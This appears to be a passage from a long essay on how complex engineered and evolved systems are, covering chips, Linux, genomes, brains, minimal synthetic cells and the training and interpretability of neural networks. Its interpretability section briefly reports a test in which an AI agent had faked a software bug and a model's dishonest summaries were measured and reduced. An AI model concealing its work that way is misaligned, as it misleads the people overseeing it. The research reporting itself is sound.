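Much of the total is repetition. The M3 Ultra consists of two copies of another Apple chip, the M3 Max, joined by more than 10,000 connections. The second copy doubles the number of transistors but adds almost nothing to the description length. Each copy also has 40 graphics cores of the same design. A common type of fast on-chip memory uses six transistors to store each bit, so a megabyte takes about 50 million transistors, all in copies of one small circuit.

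Layers of abstraction also reduce what each designer has to know. Physicists and process engineers work out how to make a reliable transistor. Other engineers combine a few transistors into a logic gate, and publish only what the gate does, how fast it is and how much space and power it needs. Designers of larger units can use the gate without thinking about electrons. Programmers work from a list of the instructions the processor accepts, and don't need to know about the gates.

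Software does most of the translation from one layer to the next. Engineers describe what a circuit should do in a language that resembles computer code. Programs turn the description into gates, find a position for each gate, route the wires and calculate whether every signal will arrive on time. Moving one gate lengthens some wires and shortens others, so the problem is strongly coupled. These programs handle millions of gates, whereas people without tools had trouble with five coupled sliders. According to LibreTexts' *Complexity engineering*, engineers used to control complexity by isolating components, and computers now make it more practical to design components that interact in complicated ways.

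Testing alone could not show that such a chip is correct. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. Engineers can instead use software to prove that the circuit follows its specification. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly because five entries were missing from a table. The fault cost Intel $475 million, and engineers took such proofs more seriously afterwards.

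Even with all these tools, prediction often fails. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only 14% of chip projects had a first manufactured version that could go into production without a redesign. Some faults go unnoticed for much longer. In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two ways of stealing data from processors that work ahead by guessing which instructions will come next. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its memory cache, which an attacker can detect by timing later operations. The affected processors gave the right answers according to their instruction lists, but those lists, the layer that programmers relied on, did not cover timing.

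Large software has less exact repetition to reduce the work. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone, passed 40 million lines in early 2025. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, with changes from around 2,000 developers. Linus Torvalds, who started the project in 1991, has the final say on each version, but he could not check every line. He takes most changes in batches from maintainers who are each responsible for one area. More than half of the code deals with particular devices, and any one computer uses only a small part of it.

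Linux development combines the planned division that Bar-Yam criticises with the trials in real use that he recommends. Developers may change the kernel's internal interfaces if they repair the code that depends on them, but they must not break users' existing programs. Linux also contains several competing file systems, the software that organises data on a disk, and users choose the one that works for them. Torvalds still decides which file systems are included. He accepted one called bcachefs in 2023 and removed it in 2025 after repeated arguments with its main developer, mostly about submitting large changes too late in the release cycle.

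## What genomes, brains and synthetic cells show

The Linux kernel's source code takes up well over a gigabyte, more than the human genome. A genome is the nearest thing an organism has to a written design, so its size allows a rough comparison between what selection and engineers have built. The comparison needs care because an adult organism contains much that its genome does not specify.

### How much a human genome holds

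One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four kinds of letter, so each takes two bits to record, and the whole copy takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little to the description length. The blogger Dynomight reports in *How Much Information is in DNA?* that the best compression programs shorten a single copy by only about 25%, to roughly 580 megabytes.

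Much of this DNA may do nothing, and biologists disagree about how much. In 2012 ENCODE, a project to catalogue the active parts of the genome, reported biochemical activity in 80% of it. This figure included any stretch that a cell copies into RNA or that certain proteins attach to, whether or not the organism benefits. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford compared humans with other mammals and estimated that natural selection protects 8.2% of the genome from change. A comparison of 240 species in 2023 gave at least 10.7%. Dan Graur argued in 2017 that the useful share cannot exceed 25%. He reasoned that if most DNA mattered, so many new mutations would be harmful that couples would need an implausible number of children to make up for those who died.

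The share of the genome under selection seems the better measure of what selection has built. If that share is 8.2%, it holds 64 megabytes; if it is 25%, it holds 194. These figures could be too low, because comparisons between species miss DNA that became useful only recently, or too high, because many positions under selection work with more than one letter and so hold less than two bits.

Dynomight prefers to ask how short your DNA could be made and still produce a person with the same looks and abilities, and guesses 2% to 25% of its present length. For both copies of the genome, that is 30 to 375 megabytes. The essay's figures are twice as large because they count the two bits per letter twice. Nobody knows how to measure this minimum length, but the guess roughly matches the range of the estimates from selection.

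### How much a brain's wiring would take

The adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a figure that *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) also uses, and on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. One way to write down the wiring is to go through each neuron's synapses and name the neuron at the other end. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36.3, bits. The full list takes

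10¹⁴ × 36.3 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 450 terabytes. That is nearly 600,000 times the capacity of one copy of the genome.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) did much the same calculation and called the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He put the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more, though his figures give slightly less than six. If each synapse could only go to one of 100,000 nearby neurons, naming the target would take 17 bits and the list would shrink to about 210 terabytes. Recording the strengths of the synapses would lengthen it again. The mismatch would still be very large in either case.

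In a small enough animal, the genome has room for a full list of the nervous system's wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its wiring takes about 7 kilobytes, while its genome can hold about 25 megabytes. The wiring is also largely the same among worms of the same inbred strain.

For larger brains, the genome has to supply rules for making connections instead of a list of them. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres also find their targets using molecules on the surfaces of other cells, so one rule about two kinds of molecule can place millions of connections. Parts of the brain also repeat similar circuits many times, and these repeats add as little to the description length as the second half of an M3 Ultra chip does.

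Chance settles many of the details of a brain's wiring. In 2020 Gerit Linneweber, Bassem Hassan and colleagues found that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of certain visual neurons, and that flies with more lopsided wiring walked straighter towards an object. An exact description of one fly's brain has to include these accidents, just as an exact description of a watch would have to include every grain of its metal.

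Learning adds information that is more useful. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of recall and recognition to estimate that an adult has retained about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. If he was roughly right, people remember about as much information as the useful part of the genome contains, and both amounts are tiny compared with the 450 terabytes in the wiring. Most of that wiring would then be repetition or accident. But memory tests are poor at measuring skills such as walking and catching, so the true amount people learn could be much larger.

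Zador thinks animals depend on learning less than most AI researchers assume. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt as soon as they hatch. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. A short set of rules must therefore be able to specify a circuit that produces a specific behavior. It is not obvious that a grid or a repeated module could do this.

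### Squeezing a neural network through a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, tested whether this is possible with artificial neural networks. They used a small network as the genome of a larger one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

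The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to imitate the resulting connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times, then measured how well a rebuilt network performed before any further training.

| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Score when rebuilt | Score of a fully trained network |
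|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network that plays a simple video game kept almost all its skill when it was compressed about 3,500-fold into a smaller network that generates it. Measured by description length, such large networks are no more complex than the small ones that generate them, despite having hundreds or thousands of times as many connections.

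Compression sometimes improved what the network learned. Ordinary training to make a simulated cheetah run fast often produced tricks such as gliding on its back. Networks rebuilt from a small genome made it run normally, and they adapted sooner when the researchers increased gravity by half. But networks rebuilt from a genome for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than networks that started from random connections. A short description apparently helps with a new task only if the old and new tasks share the regularities it contains. In a follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), connections generated by a small network stayed simple even for the newest of about thirty tasks, whereas directly trained connections became harder to compress.

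These experiments differ from biology in several ways. The researchers passed trained connections back into the genome, which real organisms cannot do. They also made the connections deterministic, whereas biological growth involves chance, although *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version that stores probabilities. Their compression of a few thousandfold is also far short of 600,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a larger brain's wiring could in principle be compressed much further. It is still unknown whether a real brain's useful wiring is regular enough for that.

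### Malmesbury's claim that organisms are too simple to design

Malmesbury (2025), in *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that organisms are simpler, by description length, than much of what engineers make. On this account, engineers cannot build a butterfly because they are not used to fitting so much function into so short a description. The usual explanation is that butterflies are too complex.

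Malmesbury compares genomes with software. Microsoft Word takes up 2.1 gigabytes. Both copies of the human genome take up 1.55 gigabytes, and only about a tenth of that, 155 megabytes, does anything useful. The bacterium *E. coli* needs only 1.25 megabytes to swim towards food, repair its envelope, fight off viruses and copy itself. A kidney filters blood with about a million tiny units called nephrons. Engineers can build a machine that filters blood, but nobody can write a 155-megabyte file from which a kidney and the rest of the body assemble themselves, starting from one cell.

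Malmesbury argues that organisms are so compressed because the error threshold and the drift barrier limit how much information a lineage can keep. His example is Pikachu, a cartoon animal. Someone might design a genome that reproduced the drawing exactly, but it would probably need more special instructions than later generations could preserve, so the animals would slowly become deformed.

A commenter suggested giving such an organism an error-correcting code, like the triple copies that would protect a message. Malmesbury replied that the drift barrier would still apply, so the rest of the copying machinery would deteriorate until errors were as common as before. Breeders could prevent this by reading the genes for that machinery and breeding only from animals with intact copies. If he is right, designers can exceed the limits of selection in a living thing only while someone maintains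 the design.

The comparison with Word is the weakest part of the argument. A file's size is only an upper limit on its description length, and Microsoft has had little reason to reduce it. Commenters recalled that Word once came on about ten floppy disks, and that .kkrieger, a three-dimensional shooting game with music and detailed scenery, takes up less than 100 kilobytes. Ordinary compression software reduces the Linux source code to about 150 megabytes, within the range of estimates for the useful part of the human genome. In 2016 Google's engineers reported that the company's shared code had about two billion lines, about fifty times as many as the Linux kernel now has. So engineers have probably built systems with a greater description length than a human genome, though by a smaller margin than raw file sizes suggest.

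Several commenters objected that description length depends on the machine that reads the code. Tetris fits in 6.5 kilobytes only for someone who already has the console, and a human genome is useless without a human egg cell. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* similarly argues that genomic "encoding" is a metaphor, because even a single protein forms correctly only under suitable conditions in the cell.

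This is true, but the translator that would make up the difference may be short. For DNA, it has to contain the relevant physics and chemistry, which are fairly compact, plus whatever the egg cell contributes. One commenter guessed that it would take at most ten megabytes. Unlike Word, which does not contain the design of a processor, the genome also contains the instructions for making nearly all of the machinery that reads it. Another commenter gave the example of a spy caught with a slip of paper that reads "85". Other people may not know what it means, but the spy's superiors cannot learn much from it that they do not already know. With some 25,000 genes, a genome can likewise specify only a limited number of particular arrangements, such as the link between two small groups of brain cells that makes a starving animal burn less energy to keep warm.

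A stronger objection is that adults contain more information than their genomes, because they learn from the outside world. The immune system does something similar without a brain. It produces huge numbers of random antibodies and multiplies the cells whose antibodies stick to an invader, so an adult's blood holds a record of past infections that is not in the inherited genome. Growth alone could not add information in this way. A computer game can generate an enormous landscape from a short seed, but searching the seeds for a landscape with a useful feature in a chosen place is as hard as searching the landscapes themselves. Malmesbury's estimate is therefore a reasonable limit for the inherited design of a body, but not for an adult brain.

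Another commenter noted that people design many things simpler than a butterfly, such as shovels. Malmesbury agreed, but said he meant things that do the same job. Something with a short description can still be hard to design because, as with rule 30, the right description is hard to find. Organisms are probably simple by description length but extremely complex by logical depth, since selection took billions of years to find them.

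### Cells with synthetic genomes

In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, about 1.08 million letters long, with only minor changes. The team put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided as *M. mycoides*. At first the cell read the new genome with its old machinery, but its descendants gradually replaced that machinery with proteins specified by the new genome. This supports Malmesbury's assumption that most of the inherited information is in the DNA, at least between close relatives.

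The team then tried to design the smallest genome that would keep a cell alive. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) reports that their first design, which relied mainly on existing knowledge of molecular biology, did not produce a living cell. They returned to testing, inserting DNA at random places in the genomes of many cells and checking which cells still grew. If a gene was often disrupted in the surviving cells, they could do without it. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that 240 of the 901 genes were essential, 432 were not, and the loss of the other 229 slowed growth by varying amounts.

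The first design failed because of those intermediate genes. A cell can often survive without any one of them, but losing many together is fatal. Some genes also do the same essential job as another gene, so each looks dispensable until both are gone. Testing genes one at a time therefore could not show how much the effect of removing one depended on which others were present.

After three rounds of design, synthesis and testing, the team produced JCVI-syn3.0, a cell with 473 genes and a genome of 531,000 letters. At two bits per letter, the genome takes up 133 kilobytes, less than many photographs, and it is smaller than that of any known natural organism that can grow and divide by itself. Nobody knew exactly what 149 of the genes did. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, 79 of these did not fit even a broad functional category. The builders had chosen every letter of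 the genome but could not explain almost a third of its genes, because they had copied them from an organism produced by natural selection.

Some of the mystery arose because biologists usually identify a gene by its resemblance to known ones. *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* points out that an unfamiliar sequence may perform a familiar function. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, proposed reasoning like an engineer, by first listing what a cell must do and then looking for the genes that do it. That approach, together with other work, suggested that several genes dispose of damaged molecules or toxic by-products, functions that were missing from earlier lists.

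In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (August 2026), Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues compared the predicted shapes of proteins from the cell's 56 unexplained protein-coding genes with known protein shapes. They proposed functions for about a quarter of the genes, including some that resemble defences against viruses. Experiments have not yet confirmed these predictions. Even if all are right, about 40 genes remain unexplained ten years after the cell first grew.

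The minimal cell also took about three hours to divide, compared with one for its parent, and often grew into irregular shapes. Restoring 19 genes fixed most of these problems, and in 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues traced normal division to seven of them, several of unknown function. Two years later, Jay Lennon's group at Indiana University reported that natural selection had restored all the fitness a minimal cell lost when its designers removed genes. This took 2,000 generations and did not require anyone to work out what was wrong with the design.

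Yeast has a genome more than twenty times as long as JCVI-syn3.0's, in 16 chromosomes. The international Sc2.0 project redesigned all of them, and a team led from Macquarie University in Sydney reported the last one in January 2025, although no single cell yet contained the full set. The designers removed stretches of DNA that can jump around the genome, moved one class of genes onto an extra chromosome and changed a signal that marks the end of a protein. These cautious edits left most genes unchanged, but some still went wrong. In the last chromosome, some inserted markers disturbed the genes beside them. The designers also added thousands of sites where an enzyme can delete, duplicate or reverse pieces of DNA at random. Researchers can switch the enzyme on and keep the strains that grow best, which lets them use selection on problems that nobody can solve by prediction.

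Language models trained on DNA have produced sequences that differ more from natural ones. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford used such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 and found 16 that worked. The virus they started from has only 11 genes and depends on its host's machinery, so writing a genome for it is much easier than writing one for a cell. As with AlphaEvolve, part of the design came from inherited examples, in this case a vast number of natural genomes, and part came from testing, and nobody could say beforehand which genomes would work.

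### Predicting what a cell will do

If biologists understood a small cell completely, they could simulate it. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford published the first model to include every known gene of an organism, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525. They drew on more than 900 publications and divided the cell into 28 processes, each modeled with its own type of mathematics. The model ran each process separately for one simulated second, then passed results between them. This works only if the cell is nearly decomposable, meaning that the processes hardly affect one another within a second. In 79% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the cell could survive the loss of a given gene.

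Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has modelled a version of the minimal cell with the 19 genes restored. Their 2022 model simulated the cell's chemistry in three dimensions for the first 20 minutes of its life. By 2026 they had extended this to a complete cycle of about 105 minutes, including chromosome copying and division. Models like these can simulate the production of a protein whose function is unknown, but not what the protein does. Because many of their reaction rates come from measurements, they show that biologists can account for much of what a cell does once they have studied it, which is easier than predicting how a new genome will behave.

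### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

For brains, the problem may lie partly in the methods. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying common methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand. The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers and games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and hobbyists had reconstructed every connection from photographs. Jonas and Kording simulated it running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the state of every transistor, which no neuroscientist can do for every neuron in a human brain.

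In one test, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study damage to small parts of a brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest affected only one or two games. Those transistors belong to circuits for simple jobs such as adding numbers, which one game happened to need in a way that the others did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some are specialised for Donkey Kong. Other methods showed that some transistors were most active when the screen had a certain brightness, and a statistical analysis of all the activity picked out the clock signal. None of this produced an engineer's description of the processor, with registers, an arithmetic unit and a list of instructions.

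Neuroscientists have objected that the test was unfair. A game is a strange unit of behaviour for a processor, and a good experimenter would have tried much simpler inputs. Chips also differ from brains in that a single broken part often stops them working. These criticisms of the experiments are reasonable, but the methods still missed the modules that the 6502's designers had laid out. They could miss a nearly decomposable structure in the brain too, so the failure to explain brains is weak evidence for Hayek's view that nobody can explain one mental process without explaining them all. Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial systems whose workings are known before relying on those methods for brains.

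## Trained neural networks and how far their builders understand them

The designers of the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied could fully explain how it works, but nobody has a full explanation of a trained neural network. Researchers can read and change any number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain, yet they usually cannot say how it arrives at an answer.

### How training divides the work

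A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. For a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Before training, people write the architecture, which fixes how the numbers combine; the objective, which measures how wrong the output is; and the update rule, which determines how the weights change.

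The usual objective is the loss. If the network gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, the loss is log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10. The update rule, gradient descent, then changes each weight *wᵢ* by

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η × ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where *L* is the average loss on a batch of text, ∂L/∂wᵢ is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and *η* is a small step size that people choose. If the slope for some weight is 0.02 and the step size is 0.1, the weight goes down by 0.002. Every weight changes at once, and the process repeats with fresh text many thousands of times.

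Finding the slopes by trial would require running the network once for every weight, or a trillion times for a single step in the largest models. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the calculation, finds them all with about as much computation as two extra runs. Ashby's selecting machine was fast only if it could test each component separately. Gradient descent works on weights that interact because it uses only the slopes at the current weights and takes small steps so that those slopes stay roughly right.

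Training therefore combines design with something close to selection, because people design a procedure that keeps whatever lowers the loss. But the procedure doesn't produce variants at random. Each step of gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight, whereas a breeder who keeps the best quarter of a flock adds at most 2 bits of information per parent. Training still shares some of natural selection's weaknesses. For example, it usually fails to learn a hidden parity rule over many signals, because no small change to the weights makes the answers noticeably better.

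After this first stage, companies train the network further on examples of good answers, and then on tasks where a person, a program or another model scores its output. People have more control over how the network is judged in these later stages, but they still don't set the weights by hand.

### Code, text and weights

The code people write to define and train a neural network can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program that can reproduce a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, defines the network in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more, which together take up about 30 kilobytes. It relies on a software library of over a million lines, and companies' own training code is much longer. Mistral Large 4, an open model of 2026, has about 1.05 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.1 terabytes, 70 million times as much as Karpathy's program.

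The training text is larger still. Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models, which has 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text.

Whether such a network is more complex than its builders depends on the measure. It has about a hundredth as many weights as a human brain has synapses, so it has fewer parts than one builder's brain. Its weights take up 2,700 times as much space as one copy of the human genome, but a file's size is only an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. Before training, the file is just as large but could be described in a few kilobytes, because its weights are random numbers that a program generates from a short seed.

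### How much a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information training puts into a network's weights by training networks on random strings. A random string has no pattern, so a network can predict it better than chance only by storing something about it. If a string of 1,000 random bits can be recorded in 400 bits using the trained network's predictions, the network has stored the other 600. The researchers added up the stored bits for larger and larger sets of strings until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

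Doubling the storage for each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 bits per weight to 3.83. Most of the bits in a weight therefore don't help the network recall its training data.

Other methods give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on networks that learned facts instead of random strings. In that work, capacity depended on how often each fact appeared in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to a different family of networks, which had to memorise random labels, and found less than a quarter as much capacity. The last column of the table multiplies each figure by the number of weights in Mistral Large 4.

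| What the network had to store | Bits per weight | Total for 1.05 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 470 gigabytes |
| Facts it saw 1,000 times | 2 | 260 gigabytes |
| Facts it saw 100 times | 1 | 130 gigabytes |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |

These totals are extrapolated from much smaller networks. The networks for which Morris and colleagues list capacities had between 80,000 and 7 million weights, so Mistral Large 4 is at least 150,000 times as large as any of them.

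Even the highest figure leaves far too little room for the training text. The Llama model could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token it trained on. It can hold some passages word for word, but from most of the text it can keep only patterns that many passages share. This fits the experiments with real text, in which, once there was more text than a network could store, the network held less about individual passages and began to learn general patterns.

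For comparison, *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates that a person remembers a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments behind the estimate. People read text, looked at pictures, or heard words or music, and minutes to days later took tests that could detect even a vague memory. Comparing their scores with those of people who had not seen the material showed how much they had retained. For every kind of material, they retained close to two bits per second of exposure. At that rate, a person who forgot nothing would accumulate about 3 billion bits over seventy years of sixteen-hour days.

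On these numbers, a network the size of Mistral Large 4 could store some 800 to 3,800 times as much as a person remembers, although the two figures measure different things. The network figures are the most that networks could be trained to hold, often of meaningless material that people remember very badly. Landauer estimated what people had actually kept from ordinary experience. He called a follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Merkle thinks Landauer's original estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

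I think a large language model stores more facts than any one of its builders knows. It is less clear whether it stores more than all of them know together. At 125 megabytes each, a thousand people remember 125 gigabytes in total, which is within the range in the table, though much of what they remember overlaps.

### Where the information comes from

The limit on deterministic processes applies to training as well. Anyone with the training code, the data and the random seed can run the training again and get the same weights, so

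K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c.

The seed is usually a single number of at most 64 bits. Large training runs don't repeat exactly, because thousands of chips add numbers in an order that varies slightly between runs, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. The right-hand side would therefore also have to include a record of those variations and of any changes engineers made to the settings during the run.

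The right-hand side is tiny for AlphaZero, which had no data, but enormous for a language model, whose data term is tens of terabytes before compression. The limit then hardly restricts the language model's weights, and the length of the file that stores them is often a tighter limit. So a language model can have a far greater description length than the code its builders wrote, but almost all of the difference has to come from the training text.

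Millions of people wrote that text, most of them without knowing they were helping to build a machine. They are much like the generations of shipwrights whose methods Hume's carpenter copied. The network's description length is no greater than that of its builders' combined work if the writers count as builders, but it is much greater if only the company's engineers count.

The network can also contain patterns that nobody deliberately put into the text. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A learner that lacks the computing power to apply the rules can still learn what kinds of object appear on the grid and how they move, neither of which is written in the rules.

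### Tracing a single answer

Builders understand much less of a network than it contains. Interpretability researchers have tried to measure and reduce this gap.

Researchers soon found that a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore began to train a second network that translates the first one's activity into "features", which are more numerous than the neurons and easier to interpret.

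Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, produced particular answers. Their method had four steps:

1. They trained a substitute for the part of the network that contains its neurons. It had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They added "error nodes" for everything the substitute got wrong.
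3. They removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram small enough to follow.
4. They tested the diagram by suppressing or exchanging features in the original network.

In one example, the researchers prompted the network for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the network produced "Sacramento". The diagram also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step route through Texas.

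In another prompt, the researchers asked the network for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the network began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the network wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

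Step-by-step accounts like these would count against Hayek's limit if someone produced them for a brain. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams captured a small fraction of what the network was doing. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. The method also takes as given the network's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another. The researchers call the complexity behind even simple answers their most consistent finding.

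They also warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety. It is much easier to explain why the network said "Austin" than to be sure that it never does something else.

### Words that a network is ready to produce

A cheaper method gives up on tracing every step. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, most of which concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. A network's layers run one after another, and each passes on a long list of numbers. The researchers asked which words a given list makes the network more likely to produce, now or later. Let *h* be the list at layer *ℓ*, and *h*_final the list at the last layer. They calculated

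J_ℓ = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ],

the average effect of a small change at layer *ℓ* on the last layer, over a thousand samples of text. Multiplying any list from that layer by *J_ℓ*, and applying the network's ordinary last step, gives a ranking of words.

The ranking often contains words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers told the network to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The ranking included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in the later ones, and the network copied the sentence as usual.

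Activity of this form never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer, and it made up only 6% or 7% of the representation of a typical concept. But this small part had a disproportionate effect on what the network reported. The researchers asked the network to think of, say, a sport and then name it. When they replaced the small part of that sport's representation with the matching part of another's, the new sport became one of the network's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the other 93% instead, this happened in only 5% of trials.

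The rankings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether the network or the method is responsible. The method can name only concepts that have a single token. Well-practised computations, such as keeping to the right tense, can bypass these representations completely. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the representations.

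The work did lead to a prediction about behaviour, which is a stronger test than explaining behaviour afterwards. If a network reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues took ten thousand unfinished tasks, added a question to each asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained the model only on the answers, which discussed principles such as honesty. They then tested it without the question. In one test, it had to summarise work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers blocked the representations of ethical words that training had added, the score rose to 0.22. In a second test, blocking them undid less of the improvement, so some of the effect must have another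 cause.

### Whether single neurons make sense after all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. He had worked on the early research that made this seem hopeless. The standard example of a confusing neuron came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He attributes the network's other confusing neurons to weak tools and faults in its architecture. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Engineers made those improvements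 to help networks learn, and made the neurons easier to interpret by accident.

The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, he split each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activity. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that nearly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

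More technical work followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict when they would fire, and concluded that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Tigges's team is also at Goodfire and includes Cammarata, so a check from outside is more valuable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* at what neurons add to a network's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

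Critics mostly doubt that this changes the larger picture. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, so Hilton's figure is best read as a strong opinion.

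The more basic difficulty is that neurons work in combination. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and describing each neuron separately reveals little about what they do together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could, together with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that features describe a network's activity piece by piece, while many behaviours come from components working together across layers. Shone and Dunlap found that making a network get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these tend to represent related concepts. If most neurons are readable, researchers will at least understand most of the parts whose interactions they have to explain, whereas Thompson's analysts could not explain what every cell in his circuit did.

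### Grown or designed

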